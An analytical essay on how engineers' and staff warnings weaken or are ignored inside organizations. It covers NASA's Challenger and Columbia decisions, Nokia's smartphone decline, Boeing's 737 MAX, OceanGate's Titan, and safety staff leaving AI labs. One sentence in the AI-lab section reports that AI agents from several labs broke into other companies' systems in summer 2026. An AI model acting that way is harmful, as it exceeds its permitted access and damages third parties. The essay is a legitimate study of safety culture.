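On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall far below freezing overnight. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), on the January 1985 flight that left soot behind several rings. A cold ring is stiffer and takes longer to fill the gap as the joint opens. In a Thiokol bench test in 1985, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened, but one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds. A ring at 50°F had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

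That evening, Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns to NASA by telephone. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Boisjoly argued that cold would slow the seal, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He knew only that the conditions were "away from goodness". Lund then recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F.

NASA's managers objected. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy pointed out that NASA had no temperature limit for the joint and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. Others remembered him asking whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. He testified that he might have used some of those words while questioning whether the data justified the limit.

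The data conflicted, since a flight at 75°F had also left soot behind a ring, and in two laboratory tests at 30°F a ring had sealed, though not in a real joint. But the managers who looked for a pattern compared only the damaged flights, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The pattern became clear when the Commission added the undamaged flights. Rings in the joints between segments had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Although it is easier to find a pattern after an accident, all these temperatures were available that night.

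Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson again argued against launching, using a sketch and photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended a launch. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody answered.

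Lund later explained that Thiokol usually had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody had flown in such cold, so neither side could prove its case, and the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof. Under the usual rule, the lack of data would have been a reason to wait. Lund said he didn't realize for several days that the roles had switched.

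### Following the rules or giving way to pressure

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident, Vaughan disputed that managers had knowingly gambled under pressure. She argued that managers and engineers had followed the rules and habits of their workplace, where flying with some damage had become normal. Schedule pressure was so much a part of their work that they could respond to it without feeling they were doing anything wrong. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses the book's conclusions.

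Some of the testimony supports Vaughan's view. The main chart Boisjoly presented that night came unchanged from an earlier briefing, and he said it also set out the reasons for continuing to fly. So until the cold forecast, even Boisjoly, the best-known critic of the seals, had accepted a case for flying with them. When Mulloy spoke late that night to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program, he did not mention the argument with Thiokol. After the accident, Mulloy still maintained that the argument was a matter for his own level because nobody had broken a launch rule. This could be an excuse, but someone who had followed the rules would also explain himself this way.

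Other evidence fits the Commission's view better. Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation within half an hour, with no new data about cold. Mason said their private discussion had brought out one point they hadn't made clearly before, that a ring could seal even with 0.125 inches cut out of it. But Mulloy testified that the tests of damaged rings had been done at ordinary temperatures, so they did not answer the engineers' concern about cold. Earlier, in February 1985, an 18-page analysis that mentioned cold was cut to one page for the top-level review, and that page didn't mention cold.

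Both explanations can be partly true. A habit of accepting damage could have made the managers' arguments sound reasonable to them, while pressure from NASA made them look for such arguments. Feynman found that the habit wasn't universal at NASA. Standards for the shuttle's main engines had slipped much like those for the seals, but he saw no such decline in the checking of its flight software. A separate group looked for faults in the software as if it were a customer, and everyone took an error at that stage very seriously. The software team had an advantage, though, because it could test its product thoroughly on the ground without endangering anyone.

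A wish to look like a good contractor probably played some part in Thiokol's reversal, but it is hard to say how large. Concern about the contract could also be a reason to speak up, as in July 1985, when Boisjoly warned that NASA might take its business to a competitor if Thiokol didn't fix the seals soon. Mason denied that NASA's criticism had made much difference to him. Lund said that Hardy's remark made him wonder what he had missed, which sounds more like sincere doubt than an attempt to impress NASA. He may also have given way to Mason, who outranked him.

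The engineers' behavior fits commitment signaling less well. Boisjoly and Thompson objected openly and repeatedly, in front of the executives who controlled their careers. Boisjoly said he later fell silent because managers had the right to decide and he had already done all he could. Ebeling did not confront the managers that night. According to the Online Ethics Center, he said in 1996 that he should have done more, but that doesn't explain why he held back. Nothing in this testimony suggests that an engineer kept quiet to win a promotion.

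### Foam strikes on Columbia

The fault that destroyed Columbia was even older. Pieces of insulating foam came off the shuttle's external fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle, which the original design rules did not allow. Designers had expected only tiny impacts, and some parts of the heat shield were so soft that lightly pressing a thumbnail into them could leave a mark. After the first flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles.

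The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA kept working on the foam but never stopped it from coming off. Shuttles returned with an average of 143 marks on their tiles, and staff came to treat the damage as a maintenance job to finish before the next launch. They called familiar damage "in-family", much as the booster engineers had called erosion "within the data base".

One serious near miss came in December 1988, when debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis. The commander said it looked as if someone had blasted the shuttle with a shotgun. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminum plate. He later told the Board that without that plate, the heat of reentry might have burned through.

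In October 2002, a chunk of foam broke off Atlantis's tank and gouged one of its boosters. The foam came from the same part of the tank that later shed the piece that hit Columbia. NASA had recorded every earlier loss it had noticed from that spot as an anomaly, which staff had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next flight. This time, managers only asked for a report and allowed two more flights before it was due, the second of which was Columbia's last.

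At the review before the first of those flights, presenters noted on one slide that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. That is weak evidence of safety, because even if foam had a 1% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, there would still be about a 32% chance of completing 112 flights without losing one to foam. The presenters also wrongly stated that the design of the foam section had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area, but the Board calculated that foam had come off there on about 10% of flights.

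The schedule gave people a reason to accept such arguments. NASA had promised to launch an important section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. The Board reported that managers praised workers for each spare day they found in the schedule, and that nobody at NASA "wants to be the one to stand up" and say a date cannot be met. This is more direct evidence of commitment signaling than anything in the Challenger testimony, because workers gained approval by finding time and had reason to expect disapproval if they said there was none. Senior managers denied undue pressure, but the Board found the workers more convincing.

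The strongest evidence of signaling would be someone expressing a doubt in private but not in the meeting, and one e-mail comes close to this. Linda Ham, who led the management team for Columbia's last mission, had attended the review of the foam slides. Neither she nor the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, questioned the argument for flying. On 21 January 2003, with Columbia in orbit, Ham wrote to Dittemore that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". However, she may have formed this opinion only after foam hit Columbia, and she was asking about the rationale mainly because it might affect the next launch.

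### The pictures nobody took

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later a large piece of foam hit its left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which military equipment could have taken. The Board counted three requests and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

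None of the requests produced a picture. Wald and Schwartz (2003) reported in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* that Ham did not know about the three requests, that NASA officially withdrew one informal request, and that a top official at headquarters turned down an Air Force agency's offer of help. Poor communication and unclear responsibility therefore caused some of the failure, and both could happen even if nobody cared about looking committed.

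Without pictures, engineers estimated the damage to Columbia with a formula called Crater. Tests had validated it for debris of up to three cubic inches, but engineers initially estimated that the piece that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater usually overestimated damage from small debris, but nobody knew how accurate it was for a piece 400 times larger.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when the normal rule required proof that it was safe. They could hardly show that the wing had serious damage without the pictures they were asking for. The same problem can arise with any new hazard if managers demand evidence of harm before they approve the test that could provide it.

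Rodney Rocha, a senior NASA engineer responsible for the heat shield, had asked for pictures himself. When he learned that managers would not pursue them, he wrote an e-mail calling their decision the wrong answer, "bordering on irresponsible", and cited NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He showed it to colleagues but never sent it. He told investigators that he did not want to jump the chain of command and that, having already raised the issue, he would defer to managers. His decision not to send it looks more like obedience than an attempt to seem optimistic. His account fits the Board's wider finding that barriers within NASA had "stifled professional differences of opinion".

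Many managers assumed that nothing could be done about serious damage to the wing, so they may have seen no point in getting a picture of it. After the accident, the Board asked NASA whether the crew could have returned safely, and NASA's engineers worked out a rescue plan and a repair plan. Both were difficult, but either might have brought the crew home. NASA had no reason to attempt them while its managers believed the foam was harmless.

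## How warnings weakened on the way up at Nokia, Boeing and OceanGate

Rocha and Mulloy each kept an objection from someone more senior at NASA, Rocha by not sending his e-mail and Mulloy by not mentioning the argument with Thiokol. In a large organization, most warnings have to pass through several people before they reach someone who can stop the work. Each person can pass the warning on, soften it or keep it to themselves.

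A warning can weaken each time a manager passes it on, and these losses compound. Suppose four managers stand between an engineer and the chief executive, and each has a 70% chance of passing a warning on at full strength. The warning then has only a 24% chance of reaching the chief executive at full strength (0.7⁴). With three managers, the chance is 34%. If the engineer instead keeps the original route and gains a second one through four other managers, the chance that at least one warning arrives at full strength is 42%, provided the two routes fail independently. If the same fear leads managers on both routes to soften the warning, the second route helps less.

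Managers can also weaken a warning without blocking it. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a fire at 20%, and the warning passes through four managers, each of whom reports three-quarters of the figure he heard. The chief executive hears 6.3%. No manager lowered the figure by more than five percentage points, and each may think his change was sensible editing. But a chief executive who would stop a launch at 10% now lets it go ahead.

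An executive who knows about these losses should not find silence very reassuring. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a project has a serious fault, and that her engineers would always report one to their own manager. If she assumes every warning reaches her, she will conclude from silence that there is no fault. If only 24% of warnings reach her, silence should lower her estimate from 30% to about 25%.

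The 70% is an invented figure. Some filtering is also necessary, because nobody could act on every worry of 10,000 employees. Experiments on the mum effect found that people are reluctant to give bad news even to strangers, so a company would lose some warnings even if nobody cared about looking committed. Nokia fits the arithmetic best, since at Boeing and OceanGate some important warnings reached the top and still failed.

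### Nokia's phones were always nearly ready

In 2007, Nokia sold 49% of the world's smartphones and Apple sold 3%. By 2010, Nokia's share had fallen to 34% and Apple's had grown to 16%. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) traces part of this decline to fear among Nokia's managers. Between November 2012 and February 2014, Vuori and Huy carried out 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts about the years from 2005 to 2010. Nobody's life depended on these warnings, but the interviews describe in unusual detail how bad news can disappear inside a company.

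Nokia learned about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch. When a market review showed that Nokia had no touch screens, the chief executive forwarded the message to his subordinates and told them to act. He and the other top managers misjudged how quickly their software teams could catch up.

Nokia's top managers feared rivals and investors. One said that an executive who missed quarterly targets would very soon lose their job. Top managers pressed the teams to work faster without fully explaining how serious the threat was. One felt unable to say publicly that Symbian, Nokia's main smartphone operating system, was no good, because he feared sales would fall. Many middle managers still believed that Nokia's products were better than Apple's, and several dismissed the iPhone because it lacked 3G, the fastest mobile connection at the time.

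Middle managers were more afraid of people inside the company. Interviewees remembered the chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, shouting at subordinates, and another executive pounding a table so hard that fruit went flying. Managers also worried that a discouraging report would end their project. They therefore agreed to dates they privately doubted. One recalled keeping quiet in a meeting about an "insanely optimistic deadline" because the thought of objecting made his heart race.

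Once managers had promised a date, they had a reason to make their progress reports fit it. One manager remembered a supervisor telling staff to move the points on a chart to the right before he presented it to executives. A software unit hid an expected delay because it thought another unit would miss its date first. It could then take six more weeks without being the one that had slipped. Few top managers understood software well enough to notice any of this from a demonstration.

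One top manager said the phones came out one or two years late, but people always talked about them as one or two months away. When a phone is two months from completion, a six-month improvement looks like a long delay. If top managers had known the phone was 18 months away, they would have seen there was time for the improvement. Instead, Nokia kept patching Symbian for one phone after another and never modernized it. In 2009, it launched a phone to beat the iPhone, the N97, and a top manager recalled the N97's failure as sudden and unexpected. A new chief executive arrived in September 2010 and turned to Microsoft for software the following February.

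### How much of Nokia's silence was about commitment

One middle manager told Vuori and Huy that people at Nokia regarded anyone who criticized the work as "not genuinely committed to it". The top managers' choices gave others a reason to sound confident. A software vice president said that when he told top managers a schedule was impossible, they cut his responsibilities, because somebody else always promised to meet it. Top managers acknowledged that they had wanted new people and had listened more to those with a clear plan than to those who seemed indecisive.

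The top managers relied on promises, which are as easy to fake as optimism. Optimistic managers may also have been more likely to get the next project, which would have left fewer people to report that the previous one was late.

A few managers depended less on the company's approval. One had made groundbreaking innovations, earned millions of euros and was known for confronting top managers directly. His independence made it easier to speak up, but a colleague said that the top managers had "completely sidelined" him.

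The other managers may not have weighed what they would gain by staying silent. One said he knew that hiding a problem would hurt him more later, and compared it to putting off a visit to the dentist. That sounds more like fear than a plan to get promoted. But this kind of silence still gave the top managers the same false impression.

The interviews have an important weakness because they began about two years after Nokia had abandoned its own software strategy, when everyone knew the outcome. Fear was also a convenient explanation for both groups. Middle managers could use it to share responsibility for their false reports with their superiors, and top managers could excuse their own decisions by saying that their staff had misled them.

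Vuori and Huy tried to limit this problem by asking people at different levels about the same events. They also found personal notes from 2005 to 2007, a consultant's report from 2007 and other material from the period that mentioned fear or a lack of courage. Of the 23 interviewees they showed their explanation to, 21 agreed with it. They then sent a summary to 331 managers and invited them to disagree, and 34 of the 37 who replied confirmed the main findings. But about 89% did not reply, and a person may recognize a plausible explanation without knowing how important it was.

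The interviews also can't show how often managers softened a report, or whether honest reports would have saved Nokia's phones. The study has no comparison company. Vuori and Huy note that Steve Jobs also frightened Apple's middle managers, and suggest that he was hard to mislead because he was closely involved in the technology. If so, fear does the most damage when a leader can't check what subordinates say.

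Financial pressure explains some of what happened at Nokia. Investors wanted good quarterly results, teams competed for resources, and selling phones in the short term took priority over rebuilding the software. Technical difficulty also mattered, because Symbian's antiquated design would have been hard to modernize even if everyone had been candid. A single dominant leader is a weaker explanation. The chairman's reputation frightened people, but he had given up daily management in 2006, and one software executive said the pressure came from the whole executive group. The interviews don't suggest that the law played much of a role.

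Commitment signals could still have played a substantial role, though fear of losing a job or a project would often have produced the same behavior. Middle managers promised results they doubted they could deliver, top managers rewarded the promises, and people treated criticism as a lack of commitment. Of the three cases, Nokia fits this explanation most clearly.

### Warnings that Boeing's leaders received

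A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. Both planes had a system called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Each plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the system repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

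The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff. Some Boeing employees had questioned why MCAS relied on a single sensor. Internal communications presented by the committee showed that Boeing dismissed these concerns, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Boeing also failed to share critical changes to MCAS with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so the regulator had less chance of catching a fault that some Boeing employees had noticed.

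Another warning was lost, perhaps for an ordinary reason. On the evening before the first crash, a different crew had the same problem on the same plane. With advice from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electrical power that MCAS was using to move the tail. The captain recorded several warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention switching off the power, so the next crew did not learn what had saved the flight. Nothing in the House report suggests that he left this out to please anyone.

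Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory near Seattle where Boeing assembled the MAX. In the summer of 2018 he recommended a temporary halt to production because he was worried about exhausted employees, late parts and a growing number of quality problems. Boeing didn't slow the line. Pierson had retired by the time of the first crash, but afterward he wrote to the chief executive in December 2018, to the general counsel in February 2019, and then to every member of the board. He said the board never replied. The second plane crashed less than three weeks after his first letter to the board.

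Boeing reduced production from 52 planes a month to 42 in April 2019 and suspended it in January 2020. Dennis Muilenburg, then the chief executive, testified that the company had examined Pierson's concerns and added some quality checks, but acknowledged that it had not changed the production rate when Pierson first raised them. Layers of management can't explain why the rate stayed the same, because Pierson's warning had reached the people with authority in his own words.

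The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the production problems Pierson identified contributed to either crash, so it would also be wrong to treat his letters as a forecast. His concerns might still have justified a pause, but the crashes don't prove that. His letters are better evidence about loyalty. He wrote that he was proud to have worked at Boeing, and he gave the company several chances to act before he approached federal agencies. This fits the surveys in which people who identify with their employer speak up more.

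### Boeing employees who approved planes for the regulator

The FAA lets some Boeing employees inspect and approve work on its behalf. They are supposed to do this independently of the company, although Boeing still pays them. An engineer may therefore have to refuse an approval that her own managers need to meet a delivery date.

Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, and more than 520 took part. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that 39% of respondents believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of that group, 80%, or about 31% of all respondents, had experienced it in more than one situation. The survey also found that 29% of respondents were concerned about the consequences of reporting such pressure. Muilenburg pointed out that 97% understood the reporting process, but employees can understand the process and still be afraid to use it.

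The survey covered several airliners, as Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* notes, so the 39% doesn't measure pressure on the MAX alone. Employees also mentioned heavy workloads and confusion about their two roles, which can feel like pressure even when nobody demands an improper approval. The survey is also a small example of lost information, because Congress got it from a whistleblower after Boeing left it out of the documents it formally handed over.

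After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to convene experts to examine Boeing's safety practices. The panel held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, analyzed seven surveys and reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents. Its February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, described a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. Boeing called safety its foundation in its policy, but the panel found no objective evidence of a commitment that matched this description. Many employees did not know the purpose of the company's safety programs.

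The panel also found several points where a warning could be lost. Boeing set up a reporting system called Speak Up in 2019, but employees doubted it would protect their anonymity, so they preferred to tell their manager. The panel could not verify that anyone tracked and resolved those concerns systematically, so a warning might go no further than that manager. In some cases, the manager who decided an employee's pay and promotion might also investigate the employee's report.

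Boeing had reorganized the unit of employees who approved planes for the FAA, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still affect an employee's salary and furlough ranking. Some employees who raised concerns described changes to their assignments that they hadn't requested. Executives had a modest financial incentive to attend to safety, since the panel calculated that product safety contributed about 4% of the company's 2022 annual bonus award.

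These findings describe Boeing after the crashes and several reforms, so they can't establish what the company was like when engineers designed the MAX. Employees may also have been guarded in the interviews, since some mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

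In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, while the panel was still working. The FAA said a Boeing employee had pressured a colleague who acted for the FAA to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The colleague had already determined that the plane did not comply with the standards.

Some employees at the FAA, Boeing's regulator, were also afraid to speak up. This made the agency less independent than it appeared as a second route for warnings that Boeing's managers had blocked. *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers* describes a survey in which FAA staff said they feared retribution from their bosses if they raised too many safety concerns. One described the message as "Don't rock the boat" with Boeing.

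The conflict of roles also existed outside Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee cites a whistleblower from the engine maker GE Aviation who had to prepare engines for a test and then judge, on the FAA's behalf, whether they conformed.

### What else explains Boeing's decisions

Money and competition explain much of the pressure at Boeing. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* lists cost-cutting and adherence to the production schedule among the committee's main themes. Stopping a factory loses money immediately, while the benefit of avoiding an accident is uncertain. Managers could therefore have refused to stop production without thinking any less of the person who asked them to.

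Technical error was essential too. Boeing's engineers wrongly assumed that pilots would respond correctly when MCAS malfunctioned. If they believed this, they could have judged one sensor sufficient without hiding any doubts. The regulations also made a questionable design easier to defend. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the plane's certification had followed them, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took the crashes of a compliant plane as evidence that the regulatory system was flawed.

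There is less reason to blame one dominant leader, because employees in several programs raised concerns about pressure, and the panel was still hearing about possible retaliation after Boeing had replaced Muilenburg. Replacing a chief executive doesn't automatically change who decides an engineer's pay.

Wanting to look committed may also partly explain why warnings weakened at Boeing. If an employee's career stalls after she refuses to approve a plane, her colleagues have a reason to be agreeable. But a manager who retaliates may just want the approval and may not be judging her loyalty. Unlike the interviews at Nokia, the evidence from Boeing rarely shows what managers concluded about the people who objected. It more strongly suggests that employees feared retaliation than that they wanted to look committed.

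### OceanGate and the Titan submersible

OceanGate was a much smaller company, and its chief executive, Stockton Rush, heard the warnings himself. OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in its submersible Titan, which imploded on a dive in June 2023, killing Rush and four others. The U.S. Coast Guard investigated and released its report on 5 August 2025 (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025).

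The best-known warning came more than five years before the implosion, when David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, wrote a report about severe problems with the design. The company fired him and threatened retaliation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Coast Guard Titan submersible investigation finds 'glaring disparities' in safety protocols*. In February 2018, he complained to the federal workplace safety agency that OceanGate had dismissed him for raising concerns about the testing of Titan's first hull. CBS News reports that the company responded with a lawsuit accusing him of breaking a confidentiality agreement.

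Dismissing one person can silence many others, as Granovetter's model implies. Coast Guard investigators found that OceanGate used the firing of senior staff, and the threat of more firings, to discourage employees and contractors from expressing safety concerns. After Lochridge left, employees had the same reason to say nothing whether they thought the hull was safe or dangerous, so their silence was almost no evidence of what they believed.

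Titan's earlier dives also provided warnings. PortNews reports that OceanGate did not investigate structural anomalies from those dives and stored the vessel between seasons in conditions that probably weakened the hull. The shuttle engineers had at least measured the damage to their seals, but OceanGate left much of the evidence unexamined.

The implosion began when part of Titan's carbon-fiber hull lost its strength. The Jerusalem Post reports that the window was rated to 650 meters, but Titan repeatedly went down to about 3,800 meters, nearly six times as deep. Technical error can't be the whole explanation, though, because Lochridge had challenged the design and OceanGate chose not to resolve his concerns.

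Money made the risky choices more attractive. Carbon fiber was cheaper than the stronger, more commonly used steel alloy, according to WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company's CEO*. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Coast Guard described a workplace culture that put the company's finances ahead of safety. A company short of money might have taken the same risks even if it had welcomed criticism.

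Weak regulation made it easier for OceanGate to keep operating Titan. According to PBS's *Titan submersible disaster that killed 5 on way to Titanic ruins*, there was no adequate domestic or international framework for such vessels. Clearer rules might have stopped Titan without any help from OceanGate's staff. But the lack of rules doesn't explain why OceanGate sued a former employee who had complained to an existing agency.

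A dominant leader explains more of the failure at OceanGate than at Nokia or Boeing. Deliso (2025), in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, reports that people repeatedly warned Rush about the danger and that the Coast Guard singled him out as a major reason for the disaster. The warnings had already reached someone with the power to act on them.

Rush may still have believed that Titan was safe enough, since he boarded it himself. Like the mortgage managers who bought houses at the peak of the market, he could have been sincere but wrong, and he had ignored the inspections and data that could have corrected him. His willingness to dive did not make his other assurances reliable, since he had falsely claimed that Boeing and NASA were partners in designing and testing the vessel.

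OceanGate staff may have stayed quiet partly to seem loyal to Rush's mission, but based on accounts of the Coast Guard's findings, the visible threat of dismissal is enough to explain their silence. Better communication between managers would also have done little to help Lochridge, because his warning had reached the company's leaders years before Titan's last dive.

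## What AI labs reward, and how staff raise concerns

Employees who warned of trouble at Nokia or OceanGate were telling leaders something they did not want to hear. At AI labs, some leaders have said publicly that AI could cause human extinction, so an employee who agrees with them is hardly being disloyal. But she may still risk her standing if she asks the company to slow down or tells an outsider what she has seen.

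### What commitment looks like at an AI lab

People at AI labs often treat their work as a mission. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, an employee named Miles Brundage was concerned about the change. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes him on why he changed his mind. He thought OpenAI had taken steps to stay focused on its mission, and many colleagues had already raised the same concern. Their worry reassured him, much as calm companions reassured the students in the smoke-filled room. It showed that his colleagues cared, but not that anyone would act. More than five years later, he resigned as head of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, and the company disbanded the team.

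Labs also work fast. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Training had started eleven days earlier, in a summer when AI agents from several labs had broken into other companies' systems. At this pace, colleagues can't easily spare the time when an employee asks for another month of tests.

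Discretion is another way to show commitment. Labs have good reason to value it, since rivals could benefit from their methods and some of their findings could help criminals. But the best person to judge a danger may work outside the company, and an employee who consults outsiders can look untrustworthy.

Employees also own part of the company. Nolan reported that Anthropic hoped to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Someone who owns 0.001% of a $1 trillion company has $10 million in shares, so a scandal that reduces the company's value by a tenth costs her $1 million. This gives her a reason to prevent accidents that would hurt the share price, but less reason to worry about harm to everyone else, because she can't lose more than her shares are worth, however large that harm is.

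Shares usually vest, or become the employee's own, only after a set time at the company. Employees therefore have a lot at stake in its success and a reason to stay, and Bénabou's model predicts the most denial under these conditions.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the warnings of 2024

OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize the company, and its policy threatened to take back stock options they had already earned if they didn't cooperate. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had to retreat from that policy, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* recounts.

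In the heater example, such a threat to $1 million of the engineer's shares would keep her silent even if she were certain of disaster, because a warning would then be worth only $500,000 to her.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign anyway. He left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He was prepared to give up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and very few people would give up that much to fake a concern.

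Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), resigned the following month. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike wrote that he had disagreed for quite some time with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. Since the people in charge knew what he thought, his case is closer to Ed Pierson's at Boeing than to the silence at Nokia.

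Ilya Sutskever, who co-led with Leike a team on the long-term dangers of AI, had announced his departure a few days before. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. He may well have meant it, but any warm farewell was weak evidence of confidence while the company could punish criticism, because people with doubts had a reason to write one too. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups.

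OpenAI's leaders replied that they did not yet know when their models would meet their safety bar, and that it was acceptable if meeting it delayed releases (Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024)). Later in May they created a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards. Fortune (2024) lists its members as four directors, including Altman, the chief executive whose priorities Leike had just criticized. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI announced at the same time that it had begun training its next frontier model.

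In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half signed anonymously. They asked labs to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for giving few details, but giving more could have meant breaking the confidentiality agreements that they said kept them from voicing their concerns. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to the new committee and an anonymous hotline.

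OpenAI's retreat on equity removed the clearest penalty for speaking out after leaving, but by then many of the likely critics had gone. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once focused on long-term risks had left, according to Nolan (2025). Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and some of those staff may have left for ordinary reasons. If the estimate is roughly right, OpenAI's staff as a group could have become less worried about those risks without anyone there changing their mind.

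### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months there, two months before any of his equity in the company would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he might have gained from criticizing only Anthropic, but he criticized both companies.

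Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes Coxon as writing that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but kept going because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

The problems Coxon describes at OpenAI and Anthropic need different remedies. The one at OpenAI could come from indifference, from the departure of worried colleagues or from motivated belief. An OpenAI employee gave a similar impression of the company in the LessWrong discussion of Kovarik's essay. If Coxon is right about Anthropic, more candor about the danger would change little there, because people already discuss it openly.

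Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers may sound more measured in public than they do in private. In the earlier cases, a gap between public and private statements was the best evidence of commitment signaling. But this gap is between what people say inside a company and what they tell outsiders, so it may reflect concern about investors and regulators more than a wish to please a boss.

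Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher with limited experience of the company, told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of the New York City Council then asked him to testify at a hearing on AI in October.

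David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic in early October. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. Robinson described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought it needed. He wanted labs to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

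This resembles Vaughan's account of NASA more than a story about ambitious people hiding their fears. Trial and error had worked well for OpenAI, much as flying with burned seals had worked for the shuttle program until the seals failed completely. Robinson later told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. Keeping to that will sometimes mean slowing down, so OpenAI and Robinson disagree less about the goal than about whether the company is meeting it.

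### The dismissals at OpenAI

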